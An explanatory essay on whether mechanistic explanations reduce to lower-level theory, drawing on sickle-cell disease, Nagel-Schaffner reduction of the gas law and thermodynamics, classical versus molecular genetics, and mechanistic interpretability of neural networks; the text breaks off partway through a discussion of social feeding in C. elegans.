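# Whether mechanistic explanations can be reduced to lower-level theory, in complex systems and in neural networks

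## What is a mechanistic explanation, and what is a reduction?

A mechanistic explanation accounts for a phenomenon by showing how organised parts produce it. A reduction uses a more basic field, such as chemistry, to derive or explain what a higher-level field, such as genetics or psychology, has established. Biologists and neuroscientists spend much of their time looking for mechanisms, and philosophers of science have argued for more than half a century over whether finding one amounts to a reduction. The same question now arises for artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language models. Engineers know the lowest level of such a network exactly but still struggle to explain its behaviour.

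Sickle-cell anaemia illustrates how a mechanism differs from a derivation. People with the disease inherit two copies of a variant gene for part of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. A one-letter change in the DNA replaces glutamic acid, which is negatively charged, with valine, which repels water, on the protein's surface. Once the haemoglobin has given up its oxygen, the valine on one molecule sticks to a water-repelling pocket on the next, as *X-ray crystallography and sickle cell disease drug discovery* describes. The molecules join into fibres, which stiffen and bend the red cell. Stiff cells block small blood vessels, and the tissue beyond them runs short of oxygen, which causes attacks of severe pain called crises.

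Timing matters too. Eaton (2019), in *Hemoglobin S polymerization and sickle cell disease*, describes a delay between the loss of oxygen and the appearance of fibres, and argues that severity depends largely on how this delay compares with the time a cell takes to pass through the smallest vessels. Eaton helped to discover the delay, and a rival theory ignores timing and looks only at how much fibre would form if the process ran to completion. But experiments suggest that nearly all of a patient's cells would sickle in that case, and patients would probably not survive it. (Those experiments measured sickling over minutes, which is slower than what happens in the body, as Eaton concedes.)

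If each parent carries one normal and one sickle copy of the haemoglobin gene, each child has a 1 in 4 chance of inheriting two sickle copies, according to *Phytomedicines and Nutraceuticals*. The ratio follows from Mendel's law of segregation. A parent's two copies separate when eggs or sperm form, so each copy has an even chance of reaching the child, and ½ × ½ = ¼. This explanation doesn't involve valine or fibres. To explain the law itself at a lower level, someone would have to derive it from molecular biology, and one disease would not be enough, since the law covers all sexually reproducing organisms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) points out.

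By Eaton's account, Linus Pauling drew two conclusions in his 1949 paper on sickle-cell disease after measuring how haemoglobin moves in an electric field. He concluded that an abnormal molecule causes the disease, and that the disease follows Mendelian inheritance, because the parents' haemoglobin looked like a half-and-half mixture of normal and abnormal. Although the same measurements supported both conclusions, the mechanism of sickling does not explain Mendel's law.

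### What counts as a mechanism

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". These changes run from set-up conditions to termination conditions. Entities are things, such as a haemoglobin molecule or a vessel wall. Activities are what entities do, such as binding, bending or blocking. In the sickle-cell case, the set-up condition is a red cell full of variant haemoglobin that is about to lose its oxygen, and the termination condition is a blocked vessel.

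Machamer and colleagues emphasize activities so heavily because they think the explanation lies in them. In a mechanism drawn as A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities, and the account has a gap wherever nobody can name the activity.

A mechanistic account can have no gaps and still be false. In 1954 James Watson proposed that RNA has holes of various shapes and that amino acids fit into the matching holes, which would line them up in the right order to form a protein. The proposal named parts and an activity that could have put the amino acids in order. It failed because most of a cell's RNA is in the ribosomes, and ribosomal RNA turned out to be very similar in species whose DNA differs greatly, so it could hardly have had the differently shaped holes that different proteins would need.

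Many philosophers now prefer a looser, "minimal" definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) sets out: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions, through their organisation, are responsible for it. This definition drops the word "regular" so that it includes mechanisms that work only once. On either definition, the boundary of a mechanism depends on the phenomenon being explained. For example, the blood vessel is part of the mechanism for an attack of pain, but part of the surroundings for the growth of a fibre.

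Povich and Craver's *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence* restates Craver's earlier test for telling a mechanism's components from things that are merely nearby. A part is a component if intervening on it changes what the whole does, and intervening on the whole changes what the part does. Passing the test is enough to show that a part is a component, but some components fail it. The walls around an engine's pistons do not change as the engine runs, and a researcher can alter a redundant part without affecting the whole.

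### Kinds of reduction

"Reduction" is the name of several different claims, and a person can accept one and reject another.

Ontological reduction is the claim that each organism or cell consists of nothing but molecules and their interactions. Nearly all biologists and philosophers of biology accept at least this much. Methodological reduction is the advice to study living things at the lowest level possible and look for molecular causes. This advice does not follow from the ontological claim, and it is more controversial, since a researcher who looks only at molecules may miss causes at higher levels, such as the time a red cell spends in a narrow vessel. Epistemic reduction explains or derives what scientists know in one field from what they know in another, and most of the philosophical dispute has been about this kind.

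Epistemic reduction comes in two forms. One form, theory reduction, derives the laws of one theory from those of a more basic theory. In Ernest Nagel's standard model, the derivation uses bridge laws that connect the terms of the two theories. A theory here is a system of statements that includes laws. Machamer and colleagues doubt that the model fits molecular biology or neuroscience. Researchers in those fields often use "theory" to mean a set of mechanism schemata, which are abstract descriptions of a type of mechanism that a researcher fills in for the case at hand. "DNA makes RNA makes protein" is one such schema. It holds almost everywhere on Earth, but some viruses go straight from RNA to protein, and others copy their RNA into DNA first. If theories in molecular biology are like this, theory reduction has few laws to work with there.

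Explanatory reduction has weaker requirements. It explains a higher-level fact by lower-level ones, usually by showing how the parts of a system bring it about. The fact can be a single event or a generalisation of modest scope, and nobody has to write out either field as a set of laws first.

The two forms also differ in how much a scientist has to know. A derivation works only if its premises include every condition that affects the result. *Allosteric control of hemoglobin S fiber formation by oxygen* notes that the condition is relatively benign in people with high levels of fetal haemoglobin, the form that babies have before the adult form replaces it. So a derivation of the illness from the mutation would need premises, in molecular terms, about fetal haemoglobin and everything else that affects the illness. Someone who only wants to explain the illness can leave out most of these conditions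 and still be right about the valine.

A derivation also does not guarantee an explanation. Povich and Craver borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Hempel, in which Boyle's law about gases is deduced from Boyle's law together with Kepler's laws of planetary motion. The deduction is valid but explains nothing. They still use derivation as a check, because if researchers understand the parts and their organisation, the behaviour of the whole should follow from their description.

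Mechanistic explanation and explanatory reduction coincide in many cases, but not all. Marie Kaiser, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, calls an explanation reductive only if it appeals to lower-level features, stays inside the system, and represents the parts in isolation from their original context. Eaton's account of severity is mechanistic, but by Kaiser's standard it is not fully reductive when the system is the red cell, because the vessel lies outside the cell.

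### Two kinds of level, three kinds of emergence

The term "lower level" is ambiguous. A level of composition is a place in a part-whole hierarchy. For example, a haemoglobin molecule is a component of a fibre, and the fibre is a component of the mechanism that deforms the cell. On Povich and Craver's view, such levels exist only within a given mechanism, so the levels in a star need not match those in a starfish, and the number of levels has to be discovered case by case. Where the hierarchy stops depends partly on who is studying it. Machamer and colleagues observe that molecular biologists stop at molecules and ions, which they treat as unproblematic, and rarely go on to quantum mechanics.

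A level of description is one of several ways to describe the same whole. "The cell sickled" is a coarse description of an event, and a complete record of how the cell's haemoglobin molecules joined into fibres and deformed it is a fine description of the same event. The finer description is still about the whole cell, unlike a description of one of its parts. David Marr's distinction between task, algorithm and physical realisation is a distinction between levels of description.

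Povich and Craver use a mousetrap to show how close the connection is in the second case. Once the trigger has dropped, the catch has slid and the bar has swung over, the trap has fired, and no further step could fail. No single part is related to the trap in this way. Saying that the parts "can't explain the whole" may therefore mean either that no part does so alone, which is nearly always true, or that all the parts, organised as they are, fall short, which is a much stronger claim. Craver, Tabery and Illari (2024), in *Notes to Mechanisms in Science*, warn that conclusions about levels of mechanisms do not apply to other things called levels, such as size scales or academic disciplines.

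The word "emergence", which opponents of reduction often use, causes similar confusion. Povich and Craver distinguish three senses. One is organisational emergence, which occurs whenever a whole can do something that its parts cannot do alone. Their example is two stacked toothpicks, which can catapult a raisin although neither can do so by itself. The opposite is an aggregate, whose property is a sum that grows in proportion as one adds parts and stays the same when one rearranges them.

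Sickling is far from aggregative. According to Eaton, the rate of fibre formation depends on about the thirtieth power of haemoglobin concentration, so a 10% higher concentration would make fibres form about seventeen times faster. Yet sickling has a mechanism. A first fibre has to pass a critical size before it can grow freely, and its surface then helps new fibres to start. Emergence in the organisational sense does not prevent mechanistic explanation, because a mechanism requires organisation.

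Epistemic emergence means that people cannot predict what the whole will do from what they know about the parts. They may have overlooked a variable, or there may be too many interactions for their minds and tools to handle. This ignorance can block a derivation while it lasts, but it implies nothing about how the world is built. Ontic emergence would mean that the world is built so that some property of the whole has no sufficient explanation in the parts, their activities and their organisation, however much anyone knew about them. It is the only one of these senses of emergence that would put a phenomenon beyond mechanistic explanation in principle. Some people believe that life or consciousness is emergent in this sense. Povich and Craver are suspicious of ontic emergence, and they point out that the toothpick example does not support it, because it shares little with organisational emergence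 except the name.

### The parts of a neural network

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) applies Machamer and colleagues' idea of mechanistic explanation to large language models. A neural network does arithmetic in a series of layers. Its weights are numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a given input, and they differ from one input to the next. In the simplest kind of layer, each unit, or neuron, multiplies the previous layer's activations by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total.

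Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most use a design called the Transformer, whose layers contain attention heads. For each token, an attention head computes how much weight to give other tokens in the text and carries over information from those with high weights.

Anyone who has a network's weights can, in principle, write the network as one mathematical function. Millière and Buckner argue that this description alone would be useless for explaining what the network does in a particular context. It is complete at the lowest level, but it does not identify the parts that produce a given behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find those parts. The label is used loosely, though. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) counts four uses, which range from the study of a network's causal mechanisms to any research on interpretability.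 The causal use is the one that matches the definitions of mechanism above.

Researchers in the field mostly describe networks in terms of features and circuits. A feature can be a property of the input that the network encodes, such as an edge in a picture or the part of speech of a word. The word also refers to the internal pattern of activations that encodes the property. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of a model that continues the sequence ABABA with B. Some attention heads detect an earlier A, and others select the token that came after it.

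Researchers can test whether a component of a trained network matters by ablation, which means switching off a neuron or a group of neurons and measuring how much worse the network performs. Neuroscientists learn from brain lesions in a similar way. A large drop in performance is evidence that the component contributes something, but it may be hard to tell what, because a single neuron often helps to encode several unrelated concepts and removing it disturbs all of them. If performance doesn't drop, the component may still matter, because the network may contain a redundant part that does the same job.

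Activation patching replaces a component's activations with the ones it produced on another input. In Millière and Buckner's example, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is", for which the right answer is "Paris", and stores the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" and gets "Berlin". In a third run, the researcher uses the German prompt again but overwrites one component's activations with those from the French run. If the probability of "Paris" rises sharply, the component carries information that the model uses to produce its answer. A separate program trained to predict the country from the activations could show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. However, the researcher cannot tell from this one swap whether the component encodes the country or already encodes the name of the capital.

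## What would it take to derive one theory from another?

Ernest Nagel treated a reduction as a logical argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* lists two conditions he set in *The Structure of Science* (1961). Connectability requires bridge laws that link every term found only in the reduced theory to terms in the more basic theory. For example, premises about molecules cannot yield a conclusion about temperature unless some premise mentions temperature. Derivability requires the laws of the reduced theory to follow logically from the laws of the more basic theory, the bridge laws and any further assumptions the case needs. If the two theories already share all their technical terms, the argument needs no bridge laws, and Nagel called the reduction homogeneous.

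Nagel thought a successful reduction was also an explanation, because he shared Hempel's view that a scientist explains a law by deducing it from another one. Deduction also guarantees a true conclusion if the premises are true. Physicists who accept the theory of molecules, the bridge laws and the other assumptions would therefore have good reason to keep using the older theory that follows from them.

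### The gas law, step by step

The standard example is the derivation of the law pV = NkT from the kinetic theory of gases, in which a gas is a collection of tiny particles that obey Newton's laws of motion. Here p is the pressure of the gas, V is its volume, N is the number of molecules, T is the absolute temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Tešić outlines the derivation in *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*, following Richard Feynman's lectures.

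Imagine a box of length L whose end wall has area A. A molecule of mass m flies towards that wall at speed vₓ and bounces straight back without losing energy, so it gives the wall a momentum of 2mvₓ. It hits the same wall again after crossing the box twice, which takes a time of 2L/vₓ. Momentum divided by time gives an average force of mvₓ²/L. Adding up the forces from all N molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives the pressure:

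p = (Nm/V)⟨vₓ²⟩

The angle brackets stand for an average over all the molecules. If the molecules have no preferred direction, the average of vₓ² is one third of the average of v², where v is a molecule's full speed. A molecule's kinetic energy E is ½mv², and so

pV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩

This equation comes from mechanics and two assumptions about the gas, namely that its molecules bounce perfectly and that they move equally in all directions. It doesn't mention temperature. The bridge law brings temperature in:

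⟨E⟩ = (3/2)kT

Substituting the bridge law into the previous equation gives pV = NkT.

Consider 28 grams of nitrogen, or 6.02 × 10²³ molecules, in a 25-litre box at 300 K, which is a warm room. By the bridge law, the average kinetic energy of a molecule is 1.5 × (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300, or 6.21 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A nitrogen molecule has a mass of 4.65 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms, so its typical speed (the square root of the average squared speed) is about 517 metres per second. Putting the energy into the mechanical equation gives a pressure of about 100,000 pascals, close to normal atmospheric pressure. (The energy here is only the energy of travelling through space. Nitrogen molecules also spin, but the spinning doesn't add to the pressure.)

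Someone who knew only mechanics could calculate the pressure of a gas from the speed of its molecules, or the speed from the pressure, but could not calculate either from a temperature of 300 K. Temperature enters the derivation only through the bridge law, which mechanics does not supply.

Physicists have good reasons for choosing this bridge law. Tešić describes two gases separated by a frictionless piston. The piston moves until the pressures are equal, then keeps jiggling because the molecules hit it unevenly. The jiggling passes energy between the gases until their molecules have the same average kinetic energy. Experience shows that two bodies in contact end up at the same temperature, so average kinetic energy evens out between gases just as temperature does.

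However, the piston alone can't show that temperature is proportional to average energy, because the square of the average energy would even out in the same way. The proportionality depends on how physicists define the temperature scale, and mechanics does not include that definition. Frigg (2008), in *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, says that pressure also needs a bridge law, because the derivation links the pressure of the gas to the momentum that molecules transfer. Tešić instead treats pressure as a mechanical term from the start, since it is force per unit area.

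### When the old law is false

Deduction from true premises yields only true conclusions, so nobody can deduce a false law from a true theory. This also creates a problem for Nagel, because many laws that scientists regard as reduced are, strictly speaking, false.

Galileo's law of free fall, which is Nagel's own example of a homogeneous reduction, can't be strictly deduced from Newton's theory. Under Galileo's law, a body in free fall near the Earth's surface accelerates at a constant rate, g. In Newton's theory, the acceleration depends on the distance from the Earth's centre. At a height h it is g × (R/(R + h))², where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. At 10 km, this is about 0.3% less than at the surface. A stone falling from there through a vacuum would take about 45 seconds to land, and about 0.06 seconds longer under Newton's theory than under Galileo's. Over a fall of one metre,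 the Newtonian acceleration changes by only about three parts in ten million, but the two theories still contradict each other. Paul Feyerabend, Lawrence Sklar and Kenneth Schaffner argued in the 1960s that strict deduction fails even in the best-known cases of reduction.

Nagel replied in 1970 that approximations could be among the auxiliary assumptions. For example, constant acceleration follows from Newton's theory if we assume that the height of the fall is zero compared with the Earth's radius, but this assumption is false of every actual fall. The philosopher Sahotra Sarkar later objected that Nagel's model is too liberal because it doesn't restrict the auxiliary assumptions at all.

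Schaffner's solution, in 1967, was to derive a corrected version of the old theory rather than the old theory itself. Bridge laws connect the corrected theory's terms to the more basic theory where necessary. The corrected theory must make more accurate predictions than the old one in almost all cases, and it must show why the old theory was wrong and why it still worked as well as it did. It must also be "strongly analogous" to the old theory, meaning that it closely resembles the old theory or gives nearly the same numbers.

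In Galileo's case, the corrected law is Newton's formula for the acceleration at height h. It gives better predictions and includes the variable Galileo left out, distance from the Earth's centre. It also explains why the omission caused so little error, since everyday falls are tiny compared with the Earth's radius of 6,371 km. Schaffner's main example was the reduction of optics to James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Augustin Fresnel had found laws for how strongly a surface reflects and refracts polarised light, and Arnold Sommerfeld derived slightly modified versions of them from Maxwell's equations. The bridge law equates the "light vector" of optics with the electric force vector.

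Schaffner's correction is necessary between levels as well as between an old theory and its successor. The Second Law of thermodynamics conflicts with the theory of molecules more seriously than Galileo's law conflicts with Newton's. Galileo's law may seem a poor test for a dispute about levels, because Newton's theory replaced it, whereas the kinetic theory describes the same gas as the gas law but on a smaller scale. *Another 100 Years of Quantum Interpretation?* (2025) separates reductions of an old theory to its successor from reductions of a large-scale theory to a small-scale one, although a single reduction can be both. Thomas Nickles drew a similar distinction in 1973 and held that only the second kind explains one theory by another. The 2025 paper argues that the first kind does too, because a successor has to explain why the old theory succeeded.

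### The generalised Nagel-Schaffner model

Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, defend a revised version of Nagel's account as the right analysis of reduction between theories. It has become known as the generalised Nagel-Schaffner model. Tešić sets it out in three steps:

1. Add boundary conditions and auxiliary assumptions to the more basic theory, and derive a special version of its laws. For the gas, this is pV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩.
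2. Use bridge laws to replace the terms of the more basic theory with those of the higher-level one. This produces the corrected higher-level law.
3. Show that the corrected law is strongly analogous to the original. For the gas there is nothing to show, because the derivation arrives at the original law itself.

The model also restricts the auxiliary assumptions, which addresses Sarkar's complaint. These assumptions must not entail the higher-level law by themselves, and they must use concepts that belong to the more basic theory. Without these restrictions, someone could "reduce" Mendel's law to the kinetic theory of gases by listing Mendel's law among the assumptions.

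Dizadji-Bahmani and his co-authors think the main aims of reduction are consistency and confirmation. They welcome explanation when a reduction provides it, but unlike Nagel they don't regard it as the main aim. Thermodynamics and the theory of molecules both describe gases and are both well supported by evidence, so physicists want to know that the two are consistent. A reduction should also let evidence for one theory support the other. If experiments support the gas law, and the gas law follows from the kinetic theory and a bridge law, then the experiments support the kinetic theory too. Tešić accepts this second aim, but he argues that the probabilities the three philosophers assigned to bridge laws in a later paper have consequences that conflict with their own model, and he proposes a revision.

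A reduction in this sense can therefore succeed without providing a mechanism. The reduction of the gas law happens to provide one, in which molecules push on the wall when they strike it. Halving the volume doubles the pressure because the molecules strike each part of the wall twice as often. But this explanation is complete by the second equation, before temperature comes in. The bridge law then translates the result into the language of thermodynamics but adds no parts or activities to the mechanism.

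Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues claim that the usual difficulties for Nagel's approach either turn out not to be problems when examined or are real philosophical questions that don't refute it. The status of bridge laws is one of the oldest of these difficulties.

### What kind of claim is a bridge law?

Frigg asks whether bridge laws are factual claims or conventions about how to use words, and, if they are factual, whether they state identities or only correlations. He also asks in what sense the more basic theory has reduced anything if the reduction depends on bridge laws, which are not part of that theory.

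Nagel thought that in any worthwhile reduction, the bridge laws are hypotheses that experiments could support or refute. The law for temperature seems to meet this standard. Together with the mass of a nitrogen molecule, it implies that nitrogen at 300 K has a typical molecular speed of 517 metres per second, and measurements could show that the molecules move at some other speed. In the generalised model, bridge laws are also factual claims, which scientists in the field put forward and may believe with different degrees of confidence. These claims need not be identities, since a reliable correlation is enough for the derivation. However, a correlation alone doesn't justify concluding that temperature *is* average kinetic energy.

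*Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* describes a stricter, textbook version of the model, which requires every concept of the higher-level theory to have a lower-level concept that applies to exactly the same things. A list of every molecular arrangement that ever produced a given temperature might meet this requirement and still be useless. Butterfield (2014), in *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization*, points out that such lists fail a condition of Nagel's, that the lower-level side of a bridge law should play a role in the lower-level theory. It can't be a million pages long or a jumble of unrelated cases. Average kinetic energy meets the condition because the derivation of pressure already uses it.

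A more ambitious reply is that scientists can deduce bridge laws rather than guess them. *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction* (Butterfield and Gomes, 2020) develops this idea from the work of the philosopher David Lewis, starting with the example of pain. Everyday psychology identifies pain by its role, meaning its typical connections with other states and with behaviour. Suppose neurophysiologists discover that the firing of certain nerve fibres, and nothing else, fills that role. It follows from these two premises that pain is the firing of those fibres. The identity is specific to one kind of creature, since pain in a mollusc may be a different brain state.

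The piston argument for temperature has the same form. Temperature is what evens out between bodies in contact, and in gases average kinetic energy evens out. But Lewis's method works only if a single quantity fits the role, and the square of the average energy also fits this one. Excluding the square requires a fuller description of the role, including how temperature is measured, which comes from thermodynamics. So the reply removes the guesswork, but the derivation still needs a premise from the higher-level theory.

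These points limit what a reduction can achieve. A person who knew all of mechanics but had no concept of temperature could not write down the bridge law or recognise the gas law as the thing to derive. But these points do not refute the generalised model, because its defenders never promised a derivation from the lower-level theory alone.

### How close is "strongly analogous"?

Sarkar also objected, in 1998, that "strongly analogous" is too vague to define reduction precisely. Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues responded by requiring the corrected theory to share all the essential terms of the original and to fit the evidence at least as well. Newton's formula meets both requirements in Galileo's case, but someone still has to decide which terms are essential.

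Mathematics can sometimes make the analogy exact. Nickles suggested that the corrected theory may turn into the old one as some quantity approaches a limit. Newton's formula approaches Galileo's constant g as h/R approaches zero, and at small heights the error is about 2h/R, so a physicist can calculate exactly how wrong Galileo's law is at any height. But Rosaler (2013), in *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics*, argues that treating old theories as limits of new ones fails in many of the cases where people do it. He prefers to compare how the two theories model the same physical system.

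Even when the size of an error is known exactly, how much error is acceptable depends on what people want to use the old law for. A delay of 0.06 seconds in a 45-second fall would matter to very few people. But at 400 km, about the height of the International Space Station, gravity is more than 11% weaker than at the surface, and no one planning an orbit could ignore the difference. So the range over which the analogy is strong also depends on the use.

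Some philosophers see no harm in this vagueness. In *Against Rigour*, Franklin (2026) uses two recent debates about reduction in physics to argue that pursuing rigour has distracted philosophers from the questions they set out to answer. Butterfield accepts that standards are informal, and adds that judgements about whether a reduction has succeeded are therefore tentative. Tentative judgements seem acceptable where the two theories differ by a small amount, as Newton's and Galileo's do, but an analogy between two laws of different kinds is harder to judge.

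### Where statistical mechanics needs help

The Second Law of thermodynamics poses this problem. Statistical mechanics, a wider theory that includes the kinetic theory, is an attempt to explain thermodynamics by combining the laws of motion for molecules with assumptions about probability. Roughly, under the Second Law, an isolated system in equilibrium stays in equilibrium. For example, if we remove a barrier that holds a gas in the left half of a box, the gas spreads until it fills the box, and nobody ever sees it gather on the left again.

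But the laws of motion permit the gas to return to the left half. If every molecule reversed its velocity, the gas would retrace its path. A theorem of Henri Poincaré's also implies that an isolated gas in a closed box will almost always return close to its starting state, given enough time. So it is impossible to derive a Second Law without exceptions from the mechanics of molecules.

Physicists hope to derive a weaker law, which Frigg calls Boltzmann's Law. In Ludwig Boltzmann's approach, entropy measures how many molecular arrangements would look the same on the large scale. A gas that fills the box has far more possible arrangements than a gas in one half, so its entropy is higher. According to Boltzmann's Law, if a system's entropy is far below its maximum, its entropy at any later time will very probably be at least as high as it is now.

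The exceptions are extremely rare. Suppose each molecule is equally likely to be in either half of the box, independently of the others. The chance that 100 molecules are all on the left is about 1 in 10³⁰. For the 28 grams of nitrogen, it is about 1 in 10 to the power of 1.8 × 10²³.

Craig Callender, a philosopher of physics, thinks that anyone who insists on deriving the exact Second Law is "taking thermodynamics too seriously". Boltzmann's Law meets Schaffner's conditions fairly well. It is more accurate than the Second Law, since systems in equilibrium do fluctuate slightly, and it explains why nobody notices the exceptions in a box of gas. But it makes a decrease in entropy extremely unlikely rather than impossible, and its definition of entropy is very different from the one in thermodynamics. The two entropies have the same values in the relevant situations, which is good evidence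 for a bridge law between them, but Frigg doubts that this is enough to justify one.

The derivation also needs assumptions that do not follow from the laws of motion. One is the equal chances in the calculation above. Another is needed because Boltzmann's reasoning about probabilities works equally well backwards in time. Given a gas that has spread through three quarters of a box, it implies that the gas was probably more spread out a moment ago, which is false if someone has just removed the barrier. To avoid this result, many followers of Boltzmann add the "past hypothesis" that the universe began in a state of very low entropy.

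The generalised model allows such additions as long as they are expressed in the terms of the more basic theory and don't entail the Second Law by themselves. Assumptions about initial conditions qualify, since they describe how matter was arranged. Whether assumptions about probability qualify depends on which theory counts as the more basic one. Statistical mechanics includes them, but Newtonian mechanics does not. So the claim that thermodynamics reduces to statistical mechanics is easier to defend than the claim that it reduces to mechanics.

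Some parts of thermodynamics are still hard to derive even with these additions. The usual argument that the state of highest entropy is the equilibrium state assumes that the molecules don't interact. This is roughly true of a thin gas but badly wrong for liquids, solids and clouds of matter that collapse under their own gravity. Thermodynamics also relies on "quasi-static" changes, which are so gentle that the system never leaves equilibrium, and Frigg says it is unclear what such a change would be in statistical mechanics. Temperature takes very different physical forms in different materials. Boiling raises the problem of infinite limits, which *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) examines in detail.

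Dizadji-Bahmani (2012), in *Neo-Nagelian reduction*, later examined two derivations of the Second Law, one from Boltzmann's approach and one from quantum statistical mechanics, and judged both only partially successful, though promising. The generalised model allows for partial reduction, in which scientists can derive some of a theory's laws but not others. The derived laws gain support from the more basic theory, and the others still depend on their own evidence. Schaffner eventually came to think that reductions in biology are nearly always partial.

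## Why did Schaffner hold that reductions in biology are partial?

Kenneth Schaffner did not at first hold that reductions in biology are partial. In 1969, two years after he proposed deriving a corrected version of the old theory, he argued that molecular biologists were in the process of reducing genetics. He qualified this in 1974, claiming that the aim of reduction was peripheral to the growth of molecular biology. Hüttemann and Love (2011), in *Aspects of Reductive Explanation in Biological Science*, take him to have meant that the philosophical model had little bearing on how biologists carried out their research. The two claims are compatible, because a philosopher can set out finished work as a derivation even if the biologists who did it were only trying to find out how a cell copies its DNA.

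By 2006 Schaffner had gone further and called sweeping reductions largely a myth. He thought that they were rare even in physics, where they depend on special conditions, and that in biology they give way to "fragmentary patchy explanations", which he considered important enough to win Nobel Prizes.

### Reduction and replacement

Schaffner widened his 1967 account into the general reduction-replacement model, which he published in 1977 and defended again in a 1993 book. Endicott, in *Reinforcing the Three 'R's*, describes the model as a continuum. At one end, the corrected theory closely resembles the old one, and scientists keep the old theory's entities. At the other end, the resemblance is weak and scientists discard those entities. In that case, the new theory has to account only for the experimental results that the old theory covered. For example, oxygen chemistry explains burning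 without phlogiston, the substance that earlier chemists thought burning released.

Until the late 1950s, geneticists typically defined a gene as the smallest piece of a chromosome that could mutate, the smallest piece that could recombine with the matching chromosome, and the section responsible for a single trait. But mutation and recombination turned out to involve smaller pieces of DNA than the section responsible for a trait. In the 1960s geneticists began to use separate names for the three units (muton, recon and cistron, respectively), and only the cistron plays roughly the role of Mendel's gene. So the most anyone could derive from molecular biology was a corrected version of genetics.

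The 1977 model already allowed for partial reduction, but only in the sense that scientists could keep an adequate part of the old theory by reducing it and replace the rest. Endicott points out that this seems to leave no room for a part that is perfectly adequate but can't be reduced, which may be true of much of classical genetics.

### Why classical genetics is hard to derive

Classical geneticists work out patterns of inheritance by crossing organisms and counting their offspring, while molecular geneticists study DNA and the molecules that cells make from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers came to doubt that the classical theory could be reduced to the molecular one, although Kenneth Waters defended the reduction in 1990.

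One reason for doubt is that molecular biology has few laws. Several critics of Schaffner argued that molecular genetics has no strong, integrated theory that a derivation could start from. *Laws, Mechanisms, and Models*, a chapter on the philosophy of biology, observes that the apparent lack of laws is one of the first things people notice about biology as a whole.

Bridge laws cause more trouble. Winther (2009), in *Schaffner's Model of Theory Reduction*, explains that Schaffner required each term of the corrected theory to apply to exactly the same things as one term, or one combination of terms, in the molecular theory. Schaffner's example was dominance. One variant of a gene is dominant over another if a single copy is enough to produce its trait. He equated dominance with a combination of facts about DNA sequences, amino acid sequences and what chemically causes what. Sahotra Sarkar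 and others objected to his assumption that the path from DNA to amino acids determines which variant is dominant, regardless of what else happens in the cell.

Critics say that classical and molecular descriptions fail to match in both directions. Different molecular arrangements can make a variant dominant. Sometimes a single working copy of a gene produces enough enzyme for the cell's needs, and sometimes a faulty protein from one copy disrupts the normal protein from the other. A single molecular arrangement can also have more than one classical description. People with one sickle copy and one normal copy of the haemoglobin gene rarely fall ill, so geneticists call the sickle variant recessive. But these people's red cells contain both kinds of haemoglobin, as Pauling's measurements indicated, so neither variant is recessive if the trait is the type of haemoglobin. The molecules are the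 same in both descriptions, so whether a variant is dominant depends on which trait geneticists mean.

A bridge law that runs in only one direction, such as "a variant with molecular structure M is dominant", is too weak for deriving a law about dominant variants from molecular theory. The law to be derived covers every dominant variant, whatever its structure, and the one-way bridge law doesn't let us infer a variant's molecular structure from its dominance. Endicott quotes a footnote in which Nagel allows one-way bridge laws but adds that the higher-level science will then not, in general, be deducible.

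Winther thinks these objections leave out a conflict between two requirements of Schaffner's model. The corrected theory has to stay close to the original, and its terms have to match molecular terms one to one. When the two fields have very different concepts, meeting either requirement makes the other harder to meet. A geneticist could split dominance into several kinds, one for each molecular cause, and give each kind its own bridge law. But the result would hardly be a version of Mendel's theory, which has one concept of dominance. Keeping that single concept would preserve the theory, but the concept would then correspond to several molecular causes instead of one.

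The conflict isn't inevitable. Mechanics and thermodynamics are also very different, yet in a gas, average kinetic energy matches temperature well enough to derive the original gas law unchanged. Winther's argument is strongest where no single lower-level quantity can match the higher-level property that well, and dominance looks like such a case.

Winther wants biologists to keep derivation as an ideal that guides research. He points out that evolutionary theory and systems biology, which models how many components interact, contain mathematical laws, and that theorists in these fields try to derive one mathematical structure from another or embed one in another. For instance, they might try to connect a model of how genes regulate each other to a model of how an embryo takes shape in one of these ways. He proposes to rebuild Schaffner's account around such relations. The proposal suits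 fields that already have equations, but it would be less useful for research that ends in a diagram of genes and cells, like the work on worms that Schaffner used as his example in 2006.

### Solitary and social worms

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long that eats bacteria. Biologists know its genome and the wiring of its 302 neurons, but they can't deduce its behaviour directly from either. Some strains feed alone and others feed in groups. The difference comes from a single amino acid, at position 215 of a receptor protein called NPR-1. Solitary worms have valine there, and social worms have phenylalanine. Solitary worms that lose the protein become strongly social, which suggests that the valine form normally suppresses grouping.

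In October 2002, Mario de Bono and his colleagues published two studies in *Nature* on social feeding in worms. In one, they destroyed the ASH and ADL neurons in social worms, and the worms began to feed alone. These nociceptive neurons detect harmful or unpleasant conditions. According to The Scientist, the researchers proposed that unpleasant stimuli promote grouping by acting on the nociceptive neurons, while signals from other neurons, which express a gene called *osm-3*, inhibit it. The other study, by Juliet Coates and de Bono, also found opposing signalling pathways.

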